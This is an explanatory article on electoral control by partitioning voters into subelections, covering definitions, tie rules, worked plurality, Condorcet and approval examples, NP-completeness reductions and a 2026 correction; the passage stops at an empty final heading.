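# Partitioning voters into subelections: election control and the United States Electoral College

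## The chair, the split and the final round: the basic model

Control by partition of voters is a way to change who wins an election, without changing anyone's preferences, by dividing the voters into groups that vote separately. It belongs to computational social choice, a field between social choice theory and computer science that studies how much computation it takes to run or subvert a voting rule. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick founded this line of work in 1992 with the paper *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* They considered an organiser who can add or remove candidates, add or remove voters, sort the candidates into preliminary rounds (in either of two ways), or split the voters.

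Splits of this kind are common, as when committees break into subcommittees, parties hold separate primaries, or legislatures draw districts. *Using Complexity to Protect Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2010) loosely compares the partition models to gerrymandering, the drawing of district lines to favour one side. The comparison is loose partly because the standard model ends with a vote of the whole electorate, which district elections lack. In the Electoral College, through which the United States chooses its president, the groups are the states, which carry unequal numbers of electoral votes. Like district elections, it has no national runoff after the state counts.

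### Elections and winners

In this literature, an election is a set C of candidates and a collection V of votes. A vote is normally a ranking of all the candidates without ties. For example, b > a > c is the ballot of someone who likes b best and c least. A voting rule takes the candidates and the votes and returns a set of winners, which may contain one candidate, several, or none. Much of the work on control concerns three rules, which Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2025) define as follows in *Approximating Electoral Control Problems*.

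- Under plurality, a candidate gets one point from each voter who ranks that candidate first, and the most points win. Candidates who share the top score are all winners.
- Under approval voting, voters do not rank. Each voter marks every candidate yes or no, and the most yeses win, again with the possibility of several winners.
- A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats each of the others head to head, meaning that more than half of the voters rank that candidate above the rival. Under the Condorcet rule such a candidate is the only winner, and if there is no such candidate, nobody wins.

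The last possibility occurs, for example, when three voters rank a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. Then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one, so every candidate loses to another.

By convention in the basic model, when only some of the candidates stand, each voter ranks those who remain in the same order as before. A voter with the ballot a > c > b therefore votes for c when the choice is between b and c. Everyone votes in the final round, and voters never vote tactically or change their minds between rounds.

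### The chair

The chair is the person or body that runs the election. The model does not specify who this is in practice, but Faliszewski and colleagues mention a central authority and a candidate's campaign committee as possibilities. The chair can alter the structure of the election (who votes, who stands, how the votes are grouped) but not the ballots themselves. This distinguishes control from bribery, where somebody pays voters to change their votes, and from manipulation, where voters misreport their preferences to get a better result.

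The chair also knows every voter's preferences before acting. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005; journal version 2007) defends this assumption in two ways. First, it is often roughly true in a small body. In a computer science department, for example, most people know where their colleagues stand after long discussions. Second, complete knowledge is a special case of any model that lets the chair's knowledge vary, so if the chair's problem is hard with complete knowledge, it is also hard in the more general model. This second defence only covers hardness results, because a fast method that needs every ballot as input may be of little use to a chair who has to guess half of them.

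### Splitting the voters

*Control in the presence of manipulators* (Fitzsimmons, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2020) illustrates the problem with a hiring decision. A department chair, who is also the senior member of the systems group, wants to hire a Dr. I. M. Systems. The chair divides the faculty into two subcommittees, one to decide which applicants teach well enough to be considered further and the other to decide which are strong enough in research. In the paper's example, the chair also dictates the votes of the other systems faculty, which goes beyond control proper. In the basic model, the chair controls only which members serve on which subcommittee, and the subcommittees' assigned tasks make no difference because each member ranks the applicants the same way on either one.

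The chair starts with an election (C, V) and a candidate c of particular interest, and assigns each voter in V to exactly one of two parts, V1 and V2. Each part holds a subelection among all the candidates in C. All the voters in V then vote in a final round among the survivors of the two subelections. All three counts use the same voting rule. If both parts nominate the same candidate, that candidate stands alone in the final round and wins it under any of the three rules above.

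Two questions arise from this one set-up:

- Constructive control: is there a split of V into V1 and V2 after which c is the only winner of the final round?
- Destructive control: is there a split after which c is not the only winner of the final round?

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick asked the constructive question. Hemaspaandra and colleagues added the destructive one for all seven of the original kinds of control. Their title is a joke about motive, since people often care less about who wins than about keeping a particular person out. The two questions are also separate for a technical reason, since a chair who cannot make a favourite win may still be able to block an enemy.

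The definition does not limit the size of the parts, so V1 may contain one voter or none. Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2014), in *More Natural Models of Electoral Control by Partition*, criticise this freedom as a poor match for real districts.

### Ties, and what counts as winning

A subelection under plurality or approval can end in a tie, so the model needs a rule for who advances. Hemaspaandra and colleagues introduced the two that are now standard. Under ties-eliminate, nobody advances from a subelection that ends in a tie for first, while under ties-promote, everyone who tied for first advances. Elimination applies only to the subelection where the tie occurred, so a candidate who ties in V1 can still reach the final by winning V2 outright. The Condorcet rule needs neither tie rule because there is never more than one Condorcet winner.

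Accounts of how the 1992 paper dealt with ties differ. According to Hemaspaandra and colleagues, its results on fast algorithms for this problem used a changed task, in which the chair had to find a split where no subelection ends in a tie. Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems*, write that the original work "ignored the issue of ties". The older account is more specific and probably more reliable. In both accounts, the 1992 paper had no rule for deciding who advances from a tied count.

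The overall result also needs a convention for ties. In the unique-winner model, constructive control succeeds only if c wins alone, and destructive control succeeds even if c ties for first place. Erdélyi and colleagues trace this convention to the 1992 paper and say it is probably still the most common. They prefer the nonunique-winner model, in which sharing first place counts as winning, and they point to published cases where the two conventions lead to sharply different results. The examples below use the unique-winner model.

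Control by partition of voters has eight versions, since it can be constructive or destructive, ties-eliminate or ties-promote, and unique-winner or nonunique-winner. Chavrimootoo and colleagues count 44 standard types of control, 24 of which involve a partition of voters or candidates.

### Five voters: winning through a tie

Hemaspaandra and colleagues use a five-voter plurality election to show how much a split can change the result under ties-eliminate. Two voters rank a > b > c, two rank b > a > c, and one ranks c > a > b. Candidate c is therefore first on one ballot and last on the other four.

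The chair puts c's only supporter in V1 and the other four voters in V2. Candidate c wins V1 with the only vote. In V2, a and b tie at two votes each, so neither advances. Candidate c enters the final round alone and wins.

Either a or b would have beaten c in the final by four votes to one. The chair's split keeps both of them out of the final only because of the tie rule. Under ties-promote, the same split sends all three candidates to the final, where c gets one vote and a and b get two each. No other split helps c under ties-promote, because at least one rival always reaches the final and c loses to either or both of them. The 1992 requirement of a tie-free split would also rule out the manoeuvre.

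One first-place vote is also the minimum c needed. Under ties-eliminate, a candidate must lead a part outright to advance from it, which takes at least one vote.

A smaller version of the same election illustrates destructive control. If one of the two b > a > c voters is removed, a wins with two first places against one each for b and c. The chair pairs one of a's supporters with b's supporter, and the other with c's. Both parts tie at one vote each, so neither nominates anybody and the final round has no candidates. By definition the chair has succeeded, because a did not win, though a real department would presumably have to hold the election again.

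### Eight voters: no ties needed

The chair's power does not depend on eliminating tied candidates. Hemaspaandra and colleagues give another plurality election in which every subelection has a single winner, so the same split works under both tie rules. Three voters rank a > c > b, two rank b > a > c, and three rank c > a > b. The chair wants c to win alone, but a and c tie for first place overall.

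The chair puts two of a's supporters in V1 with all three of c's. The remaining supporter of a goes into V2 with both of b's.

| Count | Votes for a | Votes for b | Votes for c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight voters, no split | 3 | 2 | 3 | a and c tie |
| V1 (five voters) | 2 | 0 | 3 | c goes forward |
| V2 (three voters) | 1 | 2 | 0 | b goes forward |
| Final round, all eight voters | out | 2 | 6 | c wins |

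The chair has divided a's support and chosen c's opponent in the final. No candidate has more first places than a's three, but a loses in both rooms because two of those voters are in one and the third is in the other. If a had reached the final, c would have lost by five votes to three, because b's supporters prefer a to c. Against b, c gains the votes of everyone who put a first and wins by six to two. So b, the candidate with the fewest first places, is useful to the chair because b is strong enough to win a small room but too weak to win the large one.

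This version doesn't demonstrate anything under the nonunique-winner convention, because c is tied for first place before the split and would already count as a winner.

In the destructive version, the chair wants to stop c from winning. The example now has one more b > a > c voter and one more c > a > b voter, making ten in all, and c leads outright with four first places to three each for a and b. The chair puts two of c's supporters in a room with a's three supporters and the other two in a room with b's three. Candidates a and b each win their room by three votes to two, so c is eliminated in the first round. In the final, c's supporters prefer a to b, so a wins by seven votes to three.

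The five-voter election adds forcing a tie to these means, perhaps the least intuitive of them. Under ties-eliminate, a chair can remove a strong candidate by finding a rival who ties with that candidate, although the chair would normally look for one who wins. This can mean moving voters into a part to strengthen a candidate the chair does not want to win. In the five-voter election, a and b are each harmless to c only while the other is present.

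### Two candidates: the split is powerless

All of these examples have three candidates because, under plurality with only two candidates, no split can change the unique winner.

Suppose that c and d are the only candidates and that c has more first places than d across the whole electorate. Let c1 and c2 be the numbers of first places c has in V1 and V2, and let d1 and d2 be the same for d. If c led in neither part, then c1 ≤ d1 and c2 ≤ d2, and adding these gives c1 + c2 ≤ d1 + d2, which contradicts the assumption that c is ahead overall. So c leads at least one part outright and reaches the final under either tie rule. c then wins the final, either by standing alone or by facing d before all the voters, more of whom prefer c.

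If c and d are level overall, a split cannot make either of them the sole winner. Any lead c has in one part is matched by an equal lead for d in the other, so both reach the final and tie there. If both parts are tied, both candidates advance and tie again under ties-promote, while neither advances under ties-eliminate. At most, a chair can turn a tied election into one that elects nobody. The algorithms of Hemaspaandra and colleagues incorporate this fact. In the destructive case, for plurality, Condorcet and approval voting, they output that control is impossible if c is the unique winner and has only one opponent.

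The argument extends to more than two candidates if c has a strict majority of first places. If c does not lead a part outright, some rival has at least as many first places there, so c has at most half of that part. If this happened in both parts, c would have at most half of the whole electorate. So c must lead at least one part outright, and c then wins the final because more than half of the voters rank c above everyone else. Exactly half of the first places is not enough, since in the four-voter election above a had two of the four and the chair still prevented a from winning.

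Both steps of the proof are necessary, and the second relies on the final vote of the whole electorate. Without that vote, the proof guarantees only that a majority candidate wins at least one part, which may not be enough when the parts decide the election.

### Easy, hard and impossible

With eight voters, the chair can find a winning split by trial and error, because there are only 128 ways to divide them into two groups. In general, n voters can be divided in 2^(n−1) ways, which is about 6 × 10^29 for a hundred voters. Checking every split soon becomes impractical as n grows, so the question is whether there is a faster way to find a winning one.

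Computer scientists make this precise by measuring how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of its input. A yes-or-no problem is in the class P if some algorithm always solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. Polynomial time is the usual formal standard for "fast". The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is easy to check. Control by partition of voters is in NP for all three rules above, because anyone given a split can run the two subelections and the final and see who wins. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP: a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that no such algorithm exists. NP-completeness concerns only the worst case,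 so individual elections may still be easy to control.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues use these classes to sort voting rules by how well they withstand a given type of control, closely following the 1992 terminology.

- A rule is immune if control of that type can never succeed. In the constructive case, there is no election in which the chair's action turns a candidate who was not the unique winner into the unique winner; in the destructive case, none in which it takes that status away.
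- A rule is vulnerable if control sometimes succeeds and the problem of deciding when it can is in P.
- A rule is resistant if control sometimes succeeds but deciding when it can is NP-complete.

A chair needs to know the actual split, not just that one exists. Hemaspaandra and colleagues use a separate term, "certifiably vulnerable", for cases where a polynomial-time algorithm also produces the split. Some later work, including that of Bui and colleagues, defines resistance by NP-hardness, which means being at least as hard as every problem in NP without necessarily being in NP. For the three rules here, the problem is in NP, so this definition is equivalent to requiring NP-completeness.

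Immunity is a claim about every possible election, so one counterexample refutes it. The small elections above are counterexamples for plurality, for both constructive and destructive control and under both tie rules. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that plurality is vulnerable under ties-eliminate and resistant under ties-promote.

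## Finding a winning split under plurality, and how ties make it hard

Under ties-eliminate, each part sends at most one candidate to the final round, so the final has zero, one or two candidates. This leaves the chair few possible finals, even when there are many ways to split the voters. With ten candidates, there are at most 56. The fast algorithm of Hemaspaandra and colleagues goes through the pairs of subelection results that would let c win and checks, by adding up first places, whether any split produces them.

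### What has to happen in the two parts

To win the final, c has to get there, which under ties-eliminate means winning a part outright. Call that part V1. There are then five possible results in V2:

- V2 has no voters. All the candidates tie at zero votes, and nobody advances.
- c wins V2 as well.
- c ties for first place in V2, and nobody advances.
- Some other candidate d wins V2 outright and meets c in the final.
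- Two or more candidates other than c tie for first place in V2, and nobody advances.

When c has more first places than each rival in V1, c also wins the undivided election if V2 is empty or if c wins or ties for first place there. This is because c then has at least as many first places as each rival in V2, and so more overall. The algorithm therefore starts by counting first places across the whole electorate. If c leads outright, the chair puts everyone in V1 and is done.

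If c does not lead, the chair can either give c an opponent whom c can beat or make c's rivals eliminate each other. Both options need at least three candidates.

### Nominating a beatable opponent

Suppose the chair wants c to win V1, d to win V2, and c to beat d in the final. Everyone votes in the final, so c beats d there exactly when more than half of the ballots rank c above d, regardless of the split.

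Whether c and d can both get to the final depends on first places. Write score(x) for the number of voters in the whole electorate who rank x first. All of c's supporters may as well go into V1, because moving one there from V2 helps c in V1 and makes it easier for d to lead V2. For the same reason, all of d's supporters go into V2. Any other candidate e must then finish behind c in V1 and behind d in V2. This leaves room for at most score(c) − 1 of e's supporters in V1 and at most score(d) − 1 in V2. Since every voter has to go somewhere, the plan can only work if

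score(e) ≤ (score(c) − 1) + (score(d) − 1) = score(c) + score(d) − 2

for every candidate e other than c and d. Both c and d also need at least one first place.

These conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. For each e, the chair puts supporters of e into V1 until it contains score(c) − 1 of them or none are left, and puts the rest into V2. The limits apply to each candidate separately, so the placement of e's supporters doesn't restrict the placement of anyone else's.

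Take an election with twelve voters. Five rank a > c > d, four put c first, and three rank d > a > c. Candidate a leads the full count and would beat c head to head by eight votes to four. But a's five first places equal 4 + 3 − 2, the most a can have and still be outvoted by c in one subelection and by d in the other. The chair puts c's four supporters in V1 with three of a's, and d's three supporters in V2 with the other two. Then c wins V1, d wins V2, and c beats d in the final by nine to three.

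| Count | Votes for a | Votes for c | Votes for d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve voters, no split | 5 | 4 | 3 | a wins |
| V1 (seven voters) | 3 | 4 | 0 | c goes forward |
| V2 (five voters) | 2 | 0 | 3 | d goes forward |
| Final round, all twelve voters | out | 9 | 3 | c wins |

*A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2006) uses American party primaries as an example of partition by voters, because only a party's members vote in its primary and all registered voters vote in the final election. Here, c's side wants the other party to nominate somebody c can beat. Unlike in real primaries, the chair in the model also decides which voters belong to which party.

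The algorithm tries every d whom c beats head to head. Hemaspaandra and colleagues point out that trying only the one with the most first places would be enough, but they keep the longer search because it is easier to see that it is correct. The chair's best choice of d is the strongest candidate c can beat, because a stronger d can keep a from winning V2 even when more of a's supporters vote there.

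### Forcing a tie

The twelve-voter election only just meets the condition. If a sixth a > c > d voter is added, a will tie with the leader of whichever part that voter joins. In V1 this would stop c from advancing, but in V2 a and d would tie at three votes each, so neither would advance and c would be alone in the final.

The general condition comes from the same kind of counting. The chair picks two rivals of c, say d and e, where d has no more first places than e. All of c's supporters go into V1 and all of d's into V2. To produce the tie, the chair adds exactly score(d) of e's supporters to V2, and the rest of them must fit into V1 behind c. Any further candidate f can have up to score(c) − 1 supporters in V1 and up to score(d) in V2, where drawing level only makes f part of the tie. So the plan works if

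score(f) ≤ score(c) + score(d) − 1

for every rival f of c, including d and e themselves.

This condition allows each rival one more vote than the condition for nominating d. It also doesn't depend on who beats whom, since c has no opponent in the final. So c could win the five-voter election of the previous section despite being last on four of the five ballots. There, a and b had two first places each, and the limit was 1 + 2 − 1 = 2.

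With a seventh a > c > d voter, both plans fail because a now has seven first places. Nominating d allows a at most five, and forcing a tie allows at most six. Letting a into the final doesn't help, because c loses to a, so the algorithm outputs that control is impossible.

With m candidates, the chair has to try at most m − 1 opponents and (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 pairs of them to tie, and each attempt takes about m comparisons. Once the votes are counted, the running time therefore grows roughly as m³, which is polynomial. A chair who must avoid ties altogether, as in the 1992 version of the task, only needs to search for an opponent.

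The algorithm also produces the split, because the limits specify how many of each candidate's supporters go into each subelection. But *Search versus Search for Collapsing Electoral Control Types* (Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues, 2022) explains that if, for instance, no fast method exists for factoring large numbers, then for some problems it can be easy to decide whether a solution exists but hard to find one.

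### Stopping the leader

The destructive algorithm assumes that candidate c leads the undivided election, since otherwise the chair can put every voter in V1 and c will not advance. Let d and e be the two candidates with the most first-place votes after c.

The chair first tries to keep c out of the final. This is possible whenever

score(c) ≤ score(d) + score(e).

The chair puts all of d's supporters and an equal number of c's into V1, so c and d tie there. Everyone else goes into V2, where c has score(c) − score(d) supporters. That is at most score(e), so e at least ties with c, and c advances from neither part.

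In the fourteen-voter election with seven supporters of a, four of c and three of d, the chair can stop a from winning but cannot make anyone else the sole winner. To stop a, the chair puts four of a's supporters in V1 with c's four supporters, and a's other three in V2 with d's three. Both parts tie, so nobody reaches the final.

If c has more first places than d and e together, no split keeps c out. Suppose c led neither part outright. Then some rival would have at least as many first places as c in V1, and some rival would have at least as many in V2. These would be two different rivals, because nobody matches c overall. Together they would have at least score(c) first places, which is more than any two rivals have.

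Since c will reach the final, the chair needs an opponent who ties or beats c there. The first-place condition for nominating this opponent is the same as for the beatable opponent, and only the head-to-head requirement is reversed. For example, suppose c has five first-place votes and d, e and f have two each, and all six of their supporters prefer d to c. The chair puts d's two supporters in a separate subelection. They nominate d, who beats c in the final by six votes to five.

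### Choosing the whole final

Under ties-promote, a tied part can send any number of candidates to the final. A chair who wants a particular group of candidates there can put one supporter of each into V1. Those candidates then tie at one vote each and all advance, along with whoever leads V2. With ten candidates, the number of conceivable finals rises from 56 to about a thousand, and with fifty candidates it passes 10^15.

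Under plurality, the choice of finalists can decide the result, because supporters of a candidate who is not in the final will vote for their favorite finalist instead. Each extra finalist therefore keeps some votes that would otherwise go to another. By splitting the voters, the chair can in effect choose the finalists and so determine where those votes go.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues offer much the same explanation, that any subset of the candidates may move forward, and call it "loose intuition". It doesn't establish hardness, because there are enormously many splits under ties-eliminate too, and a short calculation still determines whether the chair can succeed. To show that no such shortcut is likely under ties-promote, they use a reduction, which is a fast procedure that turns any instance of a known NP-complete problem into an election in which the chair can succeed exactly when the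 answer to the original instance is yes. A fast algorithm for the chair's problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for the NP-complete problem.

### Hitting Set as an election

The known problem is Hitting Set. Given a collection B of m items, a list of n sets of those items, and a number k, the question is whether some choice of at most k items includes at least one from every set. For example, if the items are people and the sets are committees, the question is whether k people are enough to include a member of every committee.

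The recipe makes each item a candidate and adds two more, c and w. The voters are as follows.

- 2(m − k) + 2n(k + 1) + 4 voters rank c first and w second.
- 2n(k + 1) + 5 voters rank w first and c second.
- For each set, 2(k + 1) voters rank the items in that set first, in any order, and c directly after them.
- For each item, two voters rank that item first and w second.

The election has 4m − 2k + 6n(k + 1) + 9 voters, so its size grows only polynomially with the size of the original problem. The chair wants w to win or, in the destructive version, wants to prevent c from winning.

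Only c and w have a real chance in the final, and the items matter because of the votes they hold back. Suppose that the finalists are c, w and some group of items B′. Each item outside B′ passes its two voters on to w. Each set with no item in B′ passes its 2(k + 1) voters on to c. If |B′| is the number of items in the group and ℓ is the number of sets it misses, then

votes for w − votes for c = 1 + 2(k − |B′|) − 2(k + 1)ℓ.

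If the group misses any set, the difference is at most 1 + 2k − 2(k + 1) = −1, and c wins. If it misses none, w is ahead exactly when the group has k items or fewer, because each item in the final takes two votes from w. The difference is always odd, so c and w never tie, and the proof works whether or not a shared first place counts as winning.

If the sets have a hitting set of size k, the chair can use it to build a winning split. The chair puts into V1 one voter who ranks w first and, for each item in the hitting set, one voter who ranks that item first and w second. Everyone in V1 has a different favourite, so w and the chosen items all advance. The remaining voters go into V2, where c wins. In the final, w beats c by one vote.

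For the converse, the chair must have no other way to succeed. Keeping w out of the final doesn't help, because w's supporters rank c second and c then wins comfortably. A more serious possibility is a split that keeps c out of the final. To rule this out, Hemaspaandra and colleagues use only instances of Hitting Set with n(k + 1) + 1 ≤ m − k, so that there are many items compared with the number of sets. The restricted problem is just as hard, because any instance can be put in this form by giving each set k + 1 new items that belong to no other set. A hitting set that uses one of the new items can always use an original item from the same set instead.

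With that many items, c has so many supporters that no split can keep c out of the final. To lose both parts, c would have to get at least one vote fewer than some rival in each. These would be two different rivals, with at least score(c) + 2 first places between them. But the two strongest rivals are w and one of the items, and under the restriction they have at most score(c) + 1 together. So c always reaches the final, and the chair's remaining problem is to choose the right items to go with w.

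Three statements are therefore equivalent in these elections: a hitting set of size at most k exists, the chair can make w the only winner, and the chair can stop c from being the only winner. One construction thus proves that both constructive and destructive control are NP-complete. The two goals coincide here because the constructive one concerns w and the destructive one concerns c. Chavrimootoo and colleagues proved that a constructive and a destructive control problem about the same candidate can't be identical under any voting rule. Their proof uses an election with one voter and one candidate. If the candidate wins, only the constructive goal is achievable; otherwise, only the destructive goal is.

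Hemaspaandra and colleagues use the same elections to show that plurality is resistant to destructive control by adding, deleting or partitioning candidates. This fits the proof, in which the split only determines who stands in the final.

### Thirty-five voters

To illustrate the recipe, take four items, b1 to b4, a single set {b1, b2}, and k = 1. The restriction holds, since 1 × 2 + 1 = 3 and 4 − 1 = 3. The hitting sets of size one are {b1} and {b2}.

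The election has 35 voters. Fourteen rank c first and w second, and nine rank w first and c second. Four voters belong to the set, two ranking b1 > b2 > c and two ranking b2 > b1 > c. The last eight are two voters for each item, who rank that item first and w second.

The chair puts one of w's supporters in V1 with one voter who ranks b1 first and w second. They tie, so w and b1 advance, and c wins V2. In the final, the voters of the missing items b2, b3 and b4 give w six more votes, for a total of fifteen. All four of the set's voters choose b1, so c gains nothing and stays at fourteen. Other choices of finalists give different results:

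| Finalists besides c and w | Votes for c | Votes for w | Votes for the items | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 17 | – | c |
| b1 | 14 | 15 | 6 | w |
| b2 | 14 | 15 | 6 | w |
| b3 | 18 | 15 | 2 | c |
| b1 and b3 | 14 | 13 | 6 and 2 | c |

Sending b3 forward instead of b1 fails because b3 is not in the set, so the set's four voters vote for c. Sending both fails because the second item makes w lose two votes.

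This instance is easy to solve at a glance, so the election is easy to control. Control becomes hard when the chair has to solve Hitting Set with many overlapping sets, because an item that hits one set may be a poor choice for the rest.

### Two tie rules, two different problems

The 35-voter election also shows that a chair can sometimes succeed under ties-promote but not under ties-eliminate. Under ties-eliminate, w would need either an opponent it can beat or a tie among its rivals, and it loses to c head to head by 17 votes to 18. The strongest items, b1 and b2, have four first places each. For one of them to be nominated, c could have at most 9 + 4 − 2 = 11 first places, and for one of them to take part in a tie, at most 9 + 4 − 1 = 12. c has fourteen, so no split works.

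A small change in the votes can alter that result. If all four of the set's voters rank b1 ahead of b2, then b1 has six first places, and the limit for a tie rises to 9 + 6 − 1 = 14. The chair can then put b1's six supporters in one part with six of c's, and everyone else in the other part. b1 and c tie in the first part with six votes each, and w wins the second by nine votes to c's eight, so w is alone in the final. Under ties-promote, this change does not affect the final between c, w and b1, because all four voters choose b1 there either way.

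In the five-voter election, by contrast, the chair could make c win under ties-eliminate but not under ties-promote, so neither tie rule is always more permissive than the other. Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2022), in *Separating and Collapsing Electoral Control Types*, compared all 44 standard types of control under plurality and found that no two of the voter-partition problems are the same. They also recall that earlier work had suggested the handling of ties was unimportant, which the results for plurality disproved.

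A chair under ties-promote can still search for a beatable opponent. That search involves no ties, so the twelve-voter election is just as easy to control under either rule. But because the problem is NP-complete, no fast method can also decide the remaining elections correctly unless P = NP. These include elections where the chair can succeed only by sending a well-chosen group to the final. The difficulty also depends on having many candidates. Within each part, only the number of first places for each candidate matters, so n voters and m candidates allow at most (n + 1)^m different counts in V1. A computer can go through them all when there are three or four candidates.

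*The Complexity of Online Voter Control in Sequential Elections* (2012) also uses Hitting Set in a hardness proof. In its setting, the chair must assign voters one at a time, without seeing every ballot first. Control of plurality by partition of voters is then coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose "no" answers are easy to check.

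## Other voting rules, and how much protection hardness gives

Whether the chair's problem is easy or hard depends on the tie rule under plurality, but on the chair's aim under Condorcet and approval voting. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that approval voting is resistant to constructive control by partition of voters but vulnerable to destructive control, under either tie rule. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick had already proved in 1992 that the Condorcet rule is resistant to constructive control, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues added a fast algorithm for destructive control.

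| Rule | Tie rule | Making a candidate win | Stopping a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Ties-eliminate | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Plurality | Ties-promote | Resistant | Resistant |
| Condorcet | None needed | Resistant | Vulnerable |
| Approval | Either | Resistant | Vulnerable |

The chair can stop c with just one rival in each part who does at least as well as c, but to make c win, the chair has to get c ahead of every rival in the same part. This also holds under plurality, but each plurality ballot adds to only one candidate's score, so the chair can place each rival's supporters separately. Under approval and Condorcet, one ballot can affect c's standing against many rivals at once.

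### Stopping a Condorcet winner

Suppose c is the Condorcet winner of the whole electorate. (If not, the chair can put everyone in one part and c will not advance.) If c reaches the final, c wins it, because everyone votes there and a majority prefers c to any opponent. The chair therefore has to keep c out of the final by splitting the voters so that some rival a at least ties c head to head in V1 and some rival b at least ties c in V2. These must be different candidates, because a rival who at least tied c in both parts would at least tie c overall.

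For a given a and b, only the order of these three candidates matters, so there are four groups of voters:

- W voters rank c above both a and b.
- L voters rank c below both.
- S_a voters rank a > c > b.
- S_b voters rank b > c > a.

Now add a's lead over c in V1 to b's lead over c in V2. A voter who ranks c above both rivals lowers this total by one in either part, and a voter who ranks c below both raises it by one. A voter with a > c > b raises it by one in V1 but lowers it by one in V2, and the reverse holds for b > c > a. So the total is at most L + S_a + S_b − W. Neither lead can be negative if the plan is to work, so the chair needs

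W − L ≤ S_a + S_b.

This is also sufficient. The chair puts all the a > c > b voters in V1, adds as many of the W voters as possible without putting a behind c, and sends everyone else to V2. With ten candidates, there are only 36 pairs of rivals to try.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues give an example with seven voters. Two rank c > a > b and one ranks c > b > a. The other four rank a > b > c, b > a > c, a > c > b and b > c > a. Candidate c beats each rival by four votes to three, but W − L is 1 and S_a + S_b is 2, so the chair can stop c from winning. The chair puts the a > c > b voter and one of the c > a > b voters in V1, and the other five in V2. In V1, a and c tie, so there is no Condorcet winner. In V2, b beats both a and c by three votes to two, so b is the only candidate in the final.

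### Approval voting and the 2026 correction

Under approval voting, a candidate's score doesn't change when others drop out. If c has the most approvals overall, c wins any final that c reaches, so the chair again has to stop c from winning either part. The same four groups matter, but they are now defined by approvals. W voters approve c but neither rival, L voters approve both rivals but not c, S_a voters approve only a, and S_b voters approve only b. The chair puts voters who approve a and c into V1, where they help both equally, and voters who approve b and c into V2.

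Under ties-eliminate, the condition is the same as for Condorcet. Under ties-promote, c would advance from a tie, so a and b each have to lead c by at least one vote, and the condition becomes W − L ≤ S_a + S_b − 2. This condition is not quite sufficient, because a large lead for a in V1 cannot make up for a missing lead for b in V2. The original algorithm therefore also rejected any pair for which S_a or S_b was zero. But a voter who approves both a and b can provide the missing lead for either of them, so the algorithm sometimes reported that control was impossible when it wasn't.

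In March 2026, Hemaspaandra and colleagues published a correction, after Kerstin Neu had found an example on which the algorithm failed. Their counterexample has seven voters:

| Candidates approved | Voters | Part |
|---|---|---|
| a and c | 2 | V1 |
| a only | 1 | V1 |
| b and c | 3 | V2 |
| a and b | 1 | V2 |

Candidate c has five approvals and the others have four each. Nobody approves only b, so the original algorithm rejected this pair. But a wins V1 by three approvals to c's two, and b wins V2 by four to c's three, so c is eliminated.

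The corrected algorithm rejects a pair for lack of such voters only if L is also zero. Approval voting is still vulnerable to destructive control under both tie rules, as the theorem states, and the proof for ties-eliminate needed no change. The correction also describes an eight-voter example in which S_a and S_b are both zero, but S_b is 2 in the printed numbers. The example works if those two voters approve both a and b.

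### Electing a candidate as a covering problem

The proof that approval voting resists constructive control uses a problem called Exact Cover by Three-Sets. Given 3k items and a list of sets with three items each, the problem is to decide whether k of the sets cover every item exactly once. For example, if the items are the numbers 1 to 6 and the sets are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 5}, the first two sets are an exact cover.

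For ties-promote, Hemaspaandra and colleagues' construction turns this into an election with thirteen voters and nine candidates: the six items, w, x and y.

- For each set, one voter approves y and the three items in the set.
- Three voters approve w and some of the items, chosen so that every item ends up with as many approvals as w.
- Three voters approve only x.
- Four voters approve everyone except x.

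Every candidate except x has seven approvals, and x has three. The chair wants w to win alone. Since w would tie with anyone but x in the final, the final must be between w and x, so w must win one part outright and x the other.

Across all voters, w and each item have the same number of approvals. To lead an item in V1, w must therefore trail it in V2. Only set voters can put an item ahead of w in V2, so the set voters there must cover all six items. Each of them also approves y, and three of them would make y tie with x, so the chair can use only two. Their two sets must therefore form an exact cover of the six items.

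If the chair puts the voters for {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} in V2 with x's three supporters, x wins V2 with three approvals to y's two. In V1, w wins with seven approvals, and nobody else has more than six. In the final, w beats x by seven to three. If the chair uses {3, 4, 5} instead of {4, 5, 6}, neither chosen set contains item 6, so item 6 ties with w in V1 and again in the final.

Under ties-eliminate, w would also win if V2 ended in a tie, so Hemaspaandra and colleagues use a modified construction for that case.

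### Veto and fallback voting

Under the veto rule, the candidate with the fewest last places wins. With ties-eliminate and at least three candidates, the chair can prevent any candidate from winning. The argument comes from a proof by Carleton and colleagues. Suppose the chair wants to stop p, and let d and e be two other candidates. The chair puts every voter who ranks e last in V1 and everyone else in V2. Then nobody in V1 ranks d last and nobody in V2 ranks e last, so p can at best tie in either part. A tie eliminates p, so p goes out in the first round even if every voter ranks p first.

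Veto is therefore extremely vulnerable to this kind of control, since the chair only has to count the candidates. With two candidates, the chair succeeds only if p is not already the sole winner.

Fallback voting is at the other extreme. Erdélyi, Fellows, Rothe and Schend proved in 2015 that it resists both constructive and destructive control by partition of voters, under either tie rule. Each voter approves some of the candidates and ranks only those. The count starts with first places and adds second places, then third places and so on, until a candidate has a majority. If no candidate ever does, the one with the most approvals wins. Bucklin voting uses the same count, but voters rank every candidate.

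### When two control problems are the same

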